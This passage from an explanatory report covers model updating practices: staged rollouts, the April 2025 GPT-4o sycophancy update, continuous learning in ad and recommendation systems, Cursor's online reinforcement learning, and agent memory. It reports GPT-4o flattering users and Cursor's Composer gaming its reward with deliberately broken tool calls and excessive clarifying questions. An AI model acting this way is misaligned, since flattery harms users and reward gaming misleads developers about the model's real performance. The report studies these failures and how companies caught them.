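A language model ages differently from a model that predicts a single outcome, so the rates above don't apply to it. Most obviously, it lacks recent facts. If a government raises a tax in April, a model trained the previous year will give the old tax rate. Retrieval can often fix this without changing the model's weights. Software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passage to the prompt, so the model can give the new rate.

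Retrieval works only if the system searches when it needs to, finds the current document and uses it correctly. Suppose it searches 90% of the time, finds the document in 90% of those searches and uses it correctly in 95% of the cases where it finds it. It will then answer from the current document about 77% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77$). Otherwise it may give the outdated fact, often with no sign that anything is wrong.

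Missing skills are harder to supply than missing facts. Suppose a company uses a frozen model to write programs with a software library. If a new version of the library renames a function, giving the model one line from the release notes is enough. If the new version requires programmers to organise their whole program differently, the model can read the manual but may still fall back on the old style when writing several hundred lines of code. Examples in the prompt may help, but only for that conversation.

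A company can test whether a frozen model is doing worse because it lacks facts. It gives the model questions that have become harder since its release, first without documents and then with exactly the right ones. If the score recovers with the documents, the model lacked facts and a better search system will help. If it doesn't, the company probably needs a newer model or further training.

### When freezing is the riskier choice

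The decay of the frozen model at the children's hospital in Perth can be compared with the risk of updating it. The model's error grew by about 7.9 beds between two test periods roughly four and a half years apart, or 1.75 beds a year. The simulation gives no risk per update, so these figures are invented. Suppose 5% of updates are faulty, a faulty version adds 20 beds to the daily error, and staff take two weeks to notice and repair it.

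If the hospital updates the model every $T$ years, the average extra error is

$$C(T) = \frac{rT}{2} + \frac{qLd}{T},$$

where $r$ is the yearly growth in error, $q$ the chance that an update is faulty, $L$ the extra error it causes and $d$ how long it lasts, in years. The first term is the cost of ageing, and the second is the cost of bad updates.

| Update schedule | Extra error from ageing (beds a day) | Extra error from bad updates | Total |
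|---|---|---|---|
| Never, for five years | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Yearly | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Every three months | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Monthly | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Weekly | 0.02 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Freezing is by far the worst choice here. Even if every yearly update were faulty, the total would be only about 1.6 beds, because staff would repair each fault within two weeks. Weekly retraining worked well in the actual simulation, but replaying stored records leaves out many of the failures possible in a live system, such as a broken data feed.

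Whether freezing is better depends heavily on how quickly staff notice faults. If a faulty version stayed in use until the next yearly update, freezing would be better once more than about 17.5% of updates were faulty. Freezing would also be better if the model's error grew slowly. At 0.1 beds a year, the frozen model would average 0.25 beds of extra error, while yearly updates with a 5% chance of an unnoticed fault would average about 1.05.

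The severity of a fault matters just as much. The formula treats one day with an error of 20 beds as equal to ten days with an error of 2, but a hospital might find the single day far worse. For software that recommends drug doses, or a chatbot that could lose its refusals, one bad update might do a hundred times as much harm as a bad bed forecast. With $L$ at 2,000 instead of 20 and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives a loss of 4.7 for yearly updates and 4.4 for freezing for five years.

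## How does periodic retraining with staged rollout work?

Many companies update their models without letting them learn while in use. Engineers train a new version offline on recent data, compare it with the current one on stored cases, and give it to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. If it does badly, they return users to the old version. OpenAI had most of these checks in place in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

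### From logged data to a tested candidate

Suppose an online shop receives a million customer messages a day, and a model sends each one to a department. The model chooses wrongly for 0.5% of messages, and staff redirect them. The shop logs every message with the model's choice and the department that finally answered. Because staff correct the mistakes as part of their ordinary work, the shop learns the right answers within a day or so, much sooner than a hospital that has to wait for a diagnosis.

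Engineers then select and clean the data. They remove duplicates and personal details and set some messages aside for testing. Mistakes here are easy to miss because training usually still runs. For example, if an old ordering system records missing prices as 0, the model may learn that people with free orders complain a lot. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, the company requires its engineers to mark missing values consistently instead of replacing them with constants such as 0. Its software must also fill gaps the same way in training and in use, so that the live model receives data like the data it learned from.

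The engineers train a candidate on the cleaned messages and test it on the ones they set aside. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automated retraining, recommends releasing a candidate only if it beats the current version, although a tiny improvement may be luck. This is stricter than the FDA's approach, which can accept a small drop in performance. The guide also recommends checking performance on separate groups of data. Suppose 90% of the shop's messages are in English and 10% in Spanish. If the candidate cuts the failure rate in English from 0.5% to 0.4% but doubles it in Spanish to 1%, the overall rate still falls, from 0.5% to 0.46%.

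Tests on stored messages can't cover a product the shop launches next week. They also tend to favour the current version. If it sent a billing question to the returns department and someone there answered it anyway, the log records "returns" as correct, and the test penalises a candidate that chooses "billing".

### Running the candidate in the shadows

In a shadow test, software copies live requests to the candidate and logs its answers without showing them to users. The shop can see how the candidate handles today's messages, how quickly it responds and how often it disagrees with the current version. By October 2025, Uber had shadow tests in more than 75% of its critical online uses and planned to reach all of them by the end of the year. Uber's fully automatic shadow tests mostly check whether a candidate's predictions have shifted, so a team has to do more work to learn whether the new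 predictions are better.

Users never see the candidate's answers in a shadow test, so developers can't learn how users would react to them or collect their ratings. This limit matters most for chatbots, because from the second message on, the user is replying to the current version's answer, and the candidate has to continue a conversation that it might have steered differently.

Copied requests can also mislead engineers if the two versions share storage. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, both versions use one cache, which keeps recent data ready for quick reuse. The live version has already loaded what the candidate needs, so the candidate looks faster than it is. The problem is worse for software that takes actions, because a shadow copy of a system that issues refunds would pay every customer twice unless engineers blocked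 its payments.

### A small release to real users

The candidate next goes to a small share of real users, in a step called a canary release. Google recommends this because test environments never fully match the live service, and because most of the company's incidents begin when engineers install new software or settings. A canary release limits the damage from a bad version. If the version gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of the requests it receives, only 1% of all requests fail.

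The same arithmetic can hide the fault, since a 1% failure rate may look like an ordinary bad day. Engineers therefore have to measure the canary separately and compare it with a control group that uses the old version at the same time. Comparing this Monday with last weekend would confuse the effect of the update with the effect of the day. The shop should also keep each customer in one group. Otherwise, if the new version gives a confusing answer and the customer's follow-up goes to the old version, the problem may be counted against the old version.

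The canary must run longer to detect smaller faults. Suppose the candidate gets 1% of messages, or 10,000 a day, and raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. With a control group of equal size, the formula used earlier for medical software gives about 86,000 messages per group, which takes nearly nine days. If the shop compared the canary with all the other messages, it would need about 47,000 in the canary, which still takes almost five days. The table gives the figures for faults of different sizes, with equal groups.

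| Failure rate rises from 0.5% to | Messages needed in each group | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 10% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 328,000 | 33 days | 3.3 days |
| 0.6% | 86,000 | 8.6 days | 21 hours |
| 1% | 4,700 | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| 2.5% | 580 | 1.4 hours | 8 minutes |

The shop gains little by keeping the canary at 1% for nine days. Whatever the share, it needs 86,000 canary messages to detect the rise to 0.6%, and the candidate will mishandle about 86 extra messages in the process. A larger canary reaches 86,000 sooner. Starting small limits the harm if the candidate has a much worse fault, which a 1% canary would reveal within hours. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, engineers usually hold a canary for a few hours to a day to look for severe problems such as a fivefold rise in crashes. They then widen the release to 10%, 50% and 100%, and look for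 subtler effects as the sample grows.

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping tests can contaminate each other. A team that follows this advice and runs each canary for nine days can release at most about 40 versions a year. Large companies can run canaries much faster. At peak, Uber makes more than 15 million predictions a second across about 400 uses. If that traffic were spread evenly, a 1% canary for one use would collect 86,000 predictions in about four minutes, though Uber would still have to wait to find out which predictions were right.

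Engineers who check a canary often will also get more false alarms. If two versions are equally good and a team compares them every day for nine days, stopping at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, it will reject the new version almost one time in five. Adding more metrics has a similar effect, and Google suggests using no more than about a dozen, chosen because they reflect problems users would notice.

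The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That estimate concerns software in general, whose faults often show up as crashes or errors. Those signs would not reveal a fluent wrong answer from a language model.

Companies therefore also run A/B tests, which compare how people respond to two versions. Google treats a canary as a kind of A/B test, but the aims usually differ. Companies run canaries mainly to find damage, while A/B tests can show whether users prefer the new version, spend more time with it or come back more often.

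### Rolling back and starting again

If the candidate fails, the company returns its users to the previous version. In one setup Google describes, a company keeps both versions running and switches between them by redirecting traffic, which makes switching back almost trivial but takes twice the hardware. Uber's software rolls a model back automatically if errors, response times or processor use exceed set limits. These limits don't measure prediction quality, so a model that runs smoothly but predicts poorly may stay in place until another alert or a person catches it.

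If the candidate passes every stage, it becomes the current version, and the company starts collecting data for the next one. Google Cloud lists five possible triggers for retraining: an engineer's request, a fixed schedule, the arrival of new labelled data, a drop in performance, and a significant change in the inputs.

Retraining automatically on the last trigger is risky. In Google Cloud's guide, a significant change in the data's statistical pattern is a reason to retrain, and a change in its format is a reason to stop and investigate. Uber reports that many severe incidents begin with faulty incoming data, including shifts in its pattern. Suppose the shop's messages suddenly become much shorter. If customers have started writing from their phones, retraining would help. But if a broken web form is cutting off every message after 20 words, retraining would fit the model to fragments,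 and it would probably do worse once somebody fixed the form. The data could look much the same in both cases, so a person has to find out why it changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass these checks and still be bad. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The April update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

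OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. The signals cover correctness, safety, popularity with users and other qualities, and OpenAI sets the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, it added that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the reward signals.

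Here is how this could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose that under the old training an honest answer scores 0.30 more than a flattering one, and that the three changes reduce this lead by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. Engineers who tested each change alone would find that honest answers still scored higher. With all three changes, the flattering answer scores 0.05 more, and training starts to favour it.

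OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the offline results looked generally good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process.

The A/B tests also looked good. OpenAI judges these by users' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product. The update had trained the model partly on users' ratings, so a good result on ratings was weak evidence that the model had improved. A larger test would only have made it more certain that people liked the answers. This problem arose without anyone deliberately corrupting the ratings, unlike in the attacks on chatbots described earlier.

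Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results instead and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a less flattering account. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and four employees said people preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

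OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If so, it mainly lacked a test for sycophancy. But if the employees are right, people had identified the fault before release and managers gave more weight to the numbers, so a better test might not have been enough.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The rollout was so short that OpenAI had little time to hear complaints from the first users before everyone had the update.

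OpenAI spent two days watching the results. Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions in ChatGPT's prompt, the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. By then the update had been live for four or five days.

A rollback doesn't fix problems that the restored version already had. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, called GG, was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

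The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. ChatGPT's excessive agreement continued through the spring and summer, so the update that OpenAI withdrew in April probably explains few of these cases. OpenAI's monitoring looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations.

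### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when the A/B results were good, invite some users to try versions early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first account thin, but compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

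By August 2025, OpenAI was testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the version of GPT-5 that replaced it (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward. If the same kind of scoring produced the test results, they could look better than the model's real behaviour, much as users' ratings did in April.

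Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI also extended this kind of testing to a small update. On 3 October 2025 it changed GPT-5's fast version to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published later that month, compared the new version with the one from 15 August. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted, and it added new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

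OpenAI's monitoring after release caught at least one bad update. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 6 June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated tools detected an increase in answers that might break content rules. The tests before release had evidently missed this.

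OpenAI has been less consistent about announcing changes. Its release notes now include small updates, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. The entry for a voice update in June 2025 listed known limitations, but most later entries don't. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers, because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally reduced it for the "Extended" setting too. It explained this in an entry dated 4 February, the day it corrected the mistake.

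Release notes list only what a company released, so they can't show how often testers' doubts have stopped an update. The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What the cycle gives up

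A company that retrains periodically can adapt to its users fairly quickly. OpenAI updated or replaced ChatGPT's fast model five times between 10 February and 28 May 2026, including the launch of a new default in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly. But each new version takes time, because the company has to clean the data, then train and test the model. Suppose the shop retrains once a month and each round takes six days. If customers start asking about a new kind of voucher the day after the shop stops collecting data, the model won't learn about it for about five weeks. For some recommender systems, the delay is only hours.

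The cycle also prevents most personal adaptation, because everyone gets the same weights. OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o update that no single default could suit 500 million people. It lets users choose a personality, write standing instructions and have the system remember earlier chats, all of which can change the answers without changing the weights. A system with fixed language models can also contain a part that keeps learning. OpenAI says it continuously trains GPT-5's router, the software that chooses which model answers a question, on signals such as when users switch models.

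The cycle can miss rare cases both in training and in the canary test. Suppose one message in 100,000 comes from a customer with a dangerous faulty product. The shop receives about 300 of these a month, but if its engineers train on a random sample of 100,000 of that month's 30 million messages, they can expect to include only one. A canary that handled 86,000 messages would have a 42% chance of receiving none, so the new version could mishandle all such messages and still pass. Engineers can deliberately add rare cases to the training and test data, but only if they know what to look for.

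With enough users, a company can detect even rare harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If an update doubled that share, an A/B test with about 34,000 users in each group would probably detect the increase, assuming software could recognise the signs reliably. OpenAI has far more users than that, so it could have run this test in April 2025 if it had been measuring distress. A company with 20,000 users couldn't run a test that large, however carefully it staged the release.

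## Which companies update live models within hours?

Advertising and recommendation companies update their live models almost continuously, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its language models every few hours. These companies collect huge numbers of outcomes at almost no cost, and a single mistake usually does little damage. That explains why few people object, but it is less reassuring for recommenders, whose harm could build up over months.

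### How ad systems learn from clicks

When someone searches on Google, ads compete in an auction, and Google needs to estimate the chance that the person will click each one. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described a model that made many billions of these predictions a day and learned from clicks as they arrived. In simplified form, it works like this:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p-y)\,x.$$

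Here $x$ marks which features are present, such as words in the search and the ad. The vector $w$ holds one weight per feature, and $y$ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance of a click. If the person doesn't click, the weights of the features present fall by $0.02\eta$. If the person clicks, those weights rise by $0.98\eta$, which is 49 times as much.

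Each search involves only hundreds of the model's billions of features, so an update leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. This probably makes forgetting a much smaller problem than in a language model. Google also gave each weight its own learning rate $\eta$, which shrinks as that weight sees more examples, so the weight of a rare word can still change quickly when that of a common word barely moves. Separate learning rates cut the model's ranking error (1 minus AUROC) by 11.2%, and Google regards a 1% cut as large.

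Continuous learning also gave Google an easy way to test its model. The system makes each prediction before it knows the outcome, so every search tests the model before training it. Google summarised the scores hourly and broke them down by country and topic, because a small average gain can hide losses in particular groups. But the model also influences which ads people see, and McMahan and colleagues warned that because of this feedback loop, they could not guarantee the effect of their corrections to predicted click rates.

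A system that learns quickly must handle outcomes that arrive late. A person may buy a product days after seeing the ad, and until then the ad looks like a failure. One solution is to record every ad as a failure immediately and add a success if a purchase follows. If 1,000 ads eventually produce 50 purchases, the system has learned from 1,000 failures and 50 successes, so it estimates a purchase rate $b$ of 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%. Computing $b/(1-b)$ recovers the true 5%.

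Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* compares several corrections of this kind. On a measure of how much better predictions are than a constant guess, ordinary training scored 7.8 and the best corrections scored about 13.6.

### ByteDance's minute-by-minute updates

McMahan and colleagues didn't measure how much fresh data was worth. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, did so for a recommendation system that Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described. It learns in four steps:

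1. One queue records what users do, such as clicking or liking, and another records what the system knew when it made each recommendation.
2. A program called a joiner matches the two records by a unique key to form a training example. It keeps unmatched records on disk in case the user acts days later.
3. Training machines use the examples to adjust their own copy of the model.
4. About once a minute, they send the changed numbers to the serving machines, which keep answering requests during the update.

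The model takes up several terabytes, so ByteDance doesn't send all of it with each update. Most of the model consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users and items, and only a small fraction of them change in any minute. If 100,000 embeddings change and each is 4 kilobytes, the update is about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, so ByteDance updates it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

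Liu and colleagues used a week of public advertising data to simulate how update speed affects a model's performance. They trained a model on the first five days, then let one version keep learning over the last two. The version that stopped learning had an AUROC of 79.42%. Updating the live model every five hours raised this to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. Most of the gain came from updating every five hours, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing.

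The effect was far larger in a seven-day live test than in the simulation. Continuous learning raised the AUROC of one of ByteDance's ad models by 14% to 18% compared with batch training. If the batch model's AUROC was near the simulation's 79.4%, the new model's would have been about 92%, a remarkable jump. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the batch model was retrained, so the live result shows that fresher training helped but is a poor guide to how much it would help elsewhere.

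### Faster updates since 2025

Meta has shortened the delay further for part of Instagram Reels, its short-video feed. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run there since late 2025. Its training machines compute an embedding for each video and send new embeddings to the serving machines every 15 seconds. The typical delay fell from about five minutes to about 20 seconds, and engagement with new videos rose by 5–6%. Faster updates probably account for only part of that gain, because the new system also scores every video, while the old one had no embedding for about 4% of them.

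Companies now do this with larger models that generate a recommendation piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. The recommender in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) gets an update every ten minutes and has usually learned from events less than an hour old, though it served only the users in an online experiment. According to *TAGR* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses a similar model for live-stream ads on a service with more than 400 million daily users. Kuaishou trains the model in small batches and periodically copies the new weights to its servers.

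These systems learn only partly from live users. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes another Kuaishou system, in which a reward model estimates the value of ads that users never saw, because testing those ads on real people would noticeably hurt performance. Kuaishou can then train on many more examples, but the ad model also learns any mistakes in the reward model's estimates.

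### Cursor trains on what programmers accept

Cursor has applied the same idea to language models. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

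Cursor wanted fewer bad suggestions, so it trained the model to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to succeed. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. This kind of training requires data from the current version, since a rating of an old version's suggestions says little about what the new one would do. Cursor therefore has to release each version to learn how to improve it.

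The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, rejections would have fallen from 750 to about 540 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

### Composer and its reward hacks

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor computes rewards from billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version, including a coding benchmark called CursorBench, and releases the version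 if it finds no significant decline.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and Cursor measured them itself, but users keeping an edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up.

Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days, and Jackson and colleagues mention only a check of each version against the previous one. Small losses could still add up unnoticed, as with bio-creep in medical devices, where each new device is compared with a slightly worse predecessor.

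Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One was to make broken requests to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken requests, so they couldn't lower Composer's reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure loses 1. A task with a 20% chance of success is worth $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, and a broken request is worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

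Composer's other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many. The editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

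Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulations, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users complain and alert the developers. This is convincing for tricks that annoy users, as both of these did, but much less so for a model that pleases users while harming them. The flattering GPT-4o update got good ratings, and a programmer can be satisfied with code that has a security flaw nobody finds for a year.

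### Is anyone else doing this with language models?

Cursor is the only company whose published accounts clearly describe retraining a widely used language model on live behaviour several times a day. In October 2025, RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* called Cursor's Tab the first successful case of improving a live service this way and offered an open-source imitation that includes an A/B test before release. The imitation makes the method easier to copy, but it isn't a product with users. OpenAI also trains a router continuously, but the router chooses between models and doesn't write the answers.

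The method may spread through Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that SpaceX paid $60 billion for the company and has released Grok 4.5 and 4.6, which it built with Cursor. There is no public sign that either model learns from users between releases.

Companies can also improve suggestions without live training. The data company Snowflake retrained its tool for completing database queries on selected examples, with another language model judging the results. Users' acceptance rate rose from 17.80% to 26.35%, even though the tool made 20% more suggestions. The new model was also much smaller. Snowflake may have started from a weaker position than Cursor, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but a company with 70,000 daily users could get a large improvement without learning live.

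### When is rapid updating tolerable?

Google's ads and Cursor's Tab have four things in common. Feedback is fast and plentiful, one error does little harm, the model does a single narrow task, and the company can quickly restore an older version. Recommenders meet some of these conditions only in part, though they seem to meet all four.

A video app can record within seconds whether someone watched a video, but not whether they slept badly or later wished they had stopped. Na and colleagues judge their system mainly by prediction error, engagement and how well it finds new videos, and the reward model in *TAGR* estimates engagement and commercial value. In a talk on its ad system, Google (2013) argued that search ads align everyone's incentives because Google gets paid only when a user clicks, so it wants to show relevant ads. This argument is reasonable when someone is looking for a plumber,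 though misleading ads get clicks too. It is weaker for a video feed, which can earn more by keeping people watching longer than they would like.

One bad recommendation wastes a few seconds, but small changes can add up. Suppose an app shows a teenager 200 videos a day, 4 of them about extreme dieting, and that number rises by one each week because she watches them to the end. After six months she sees 30 a day. No single update made a noticeable difference, and her engagement may have risen throughout. This example is invented, and the engineering papers don't measure how often such things happen.

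A company could look for this kind of harm by keeping a random group of users on a slower-learning system for six months, then asking them and users on the faster system about their wellbeing. Like ByteDance's week-long ad test, this would compare two ways of learning instead of two fixed versions. A model that changes every ten minutes goes through 1,008 versions in a week, too many to test one by one for slow effects.

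Predicting a click is a narrow task that produces one number, which the company can soon check. A recommender makes similar predictions, but they decide much of what hundreds of millions of people see. Cursor's Composer already has a broader job than Tab, and in October 2026 Cursor let its agents click and type in any application on a programmer's computer, according to *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur* (2026). A programmer can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion in Tab, but a wrong click in an email or payment program could be harmful and hard to undo. If Cursor trains on these sessions too, it will be using rapid updates where errors can do more harm.

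**Rollback.** A company can replace a live model very quickly. The system in *RecoGEM* (2026) prepares and checks the next version away from live traffic, then switches to it by changing a pointer, a record of which version to use. If the company keeps the old version ready, it could presumably switch back just as fast, which works well against a sudden fault. ByteDance saves its training machines' state once a day, mainly to recover from hardware failures, and found that losing a day's learning on one machine in a thousand hardly mattered.

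Restoring yesterday's copy of the model doesn't fix harm that builds up slowly, because that copy has the same problem. A copy from six months ago might not, but it would have no data on the videos and users that have arrived since. Even if the company restored the older copy, it would keep learning from people whose habits the newer versions had helped to form.

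## Is an agent frozen if its weights are fixed but its memory grows?

Cursor teaches its models by changing their weights every few hours. An agent (a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and take actions) can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by writing notes about what happened and reading them in later tasks. Such an agent is locked in the sense that its weights don't change, but adaptive in the sense that it learns from use.

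Some notes record preferences, such as a user's taste for short answers, or rules for particular situations. Others are skills, which are procedures or small programs that the agent saves and runs again. Some agents also rewrite their own standing instructions. In the earlier formula, $y = f(x;\theta,p,m,e)$, the weights $\theta$ stay the same while the memory $m$ changes, and sometimes the prompt $p$ and the tools $e$ change too.

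### One write and one read

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, publish the prompts and checks that their agent uses to learn. Their memory system is called Spark. Suppose a bank's agent, in an invented example, deals with a customer who is still paying for a gym she has left. The agent refunds the latest charge and ends the conversation. The bank's procedure was to block the gym's future charges and then open a dispute. The agent writes to its memory in four steps:

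1. After the conversation, software sends the agent the verdict that it failed, the correct actions, and a list of the differences from what it did.
2. The agent writes one rule: "When a customer disputes a repeated charge from a company she has left, block the company's future charges, then open a dispute." It adds a title and a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation.
3. The software checks that the rule contains the exact actions. If any are missing, it refuses to save the rule and lists the gaps.
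4. Spark screens out malicious or worthless entries and merges duplicates.

A month later, a man complains about charges from a streaming service he has cancelled. A reminder attached to his first message prompts the agent to search its memory, and the search returns the rule, which becomes part of the text that the model reads. Before doing anything important, the agent has to follow the rule or explain why it doesn't apply. It blocks the charges and opens a dispute, although its weights are the same as when it failed.

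The agent can't save anything during a conversation, because it might record a confident mistake as a fact. That precaution works only if the verdict the agent receives afterwards is right.

### How much the agent learned

Tablan and colleagues tested this on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a public test for customer-service agents. Another language model played the customer. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and change a database, and it succeeded if the database ended in the right state. Leading models solve about 25% of the tasks in one attempt, and only about 40% when given the crucial documents in advance.

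The researchers ran every task four times, completing one round of all 97 before starting the next. A baseline agent searched the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model and what it learned from | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
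|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's memory | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's memory | 31.4% | 46 |

The gains mostly grew from round to round. Without memory, Mistral solved 5 to 7 tasks per round. With corrections, it solved 9 in the first round, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth. Sonnet went from 26 to 48 with corrections, while its baseline started at 22 and stayed roughly flat.

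Most of this is probably the agent learning to handle situations it has met before. By the last tasks of the first round, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet it did about as well in that round as the baseline, so lessons from one task seem to have helped little with a different one. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how the agent copes with new kinds of task. They argue that the agent isn't simply memorising answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent still has to recognise the situation. Mistral still failed about three quarters of the tasks in the fourth round, even though it had received the solutions to the ones it had failed earlier.

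Mistral's knowledge was also less reliable when it learned from corrections than from verdicts. When it solved a task in one round, it solved it again in the next 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. The baseline, which had no memory, did so 61% of the time.

For the last rows of each model in the table, one model read a frozen copy of the memory that the other had built with corrections. Both models improved. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, because Sonnet had solved many more tasks. On tasks that the writer had solved but the reader had never solved alone, the reader succeeded in about 31% of attempts, whichever model was reading, though for Sonnet this covers only seven tasks.

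Tablan and colleagues, who work for The Memory Company and built Spark, ran each condition only once, but the improvement from corrections is large enough to be credible despite that. The feedback was always correct, which a real bank couldn't guarantee. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a rule it has saved as verified, so a single wrong verdict could put a bad rule into its memory, and the agent would then protect it.

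### When experience makes an agent less careful

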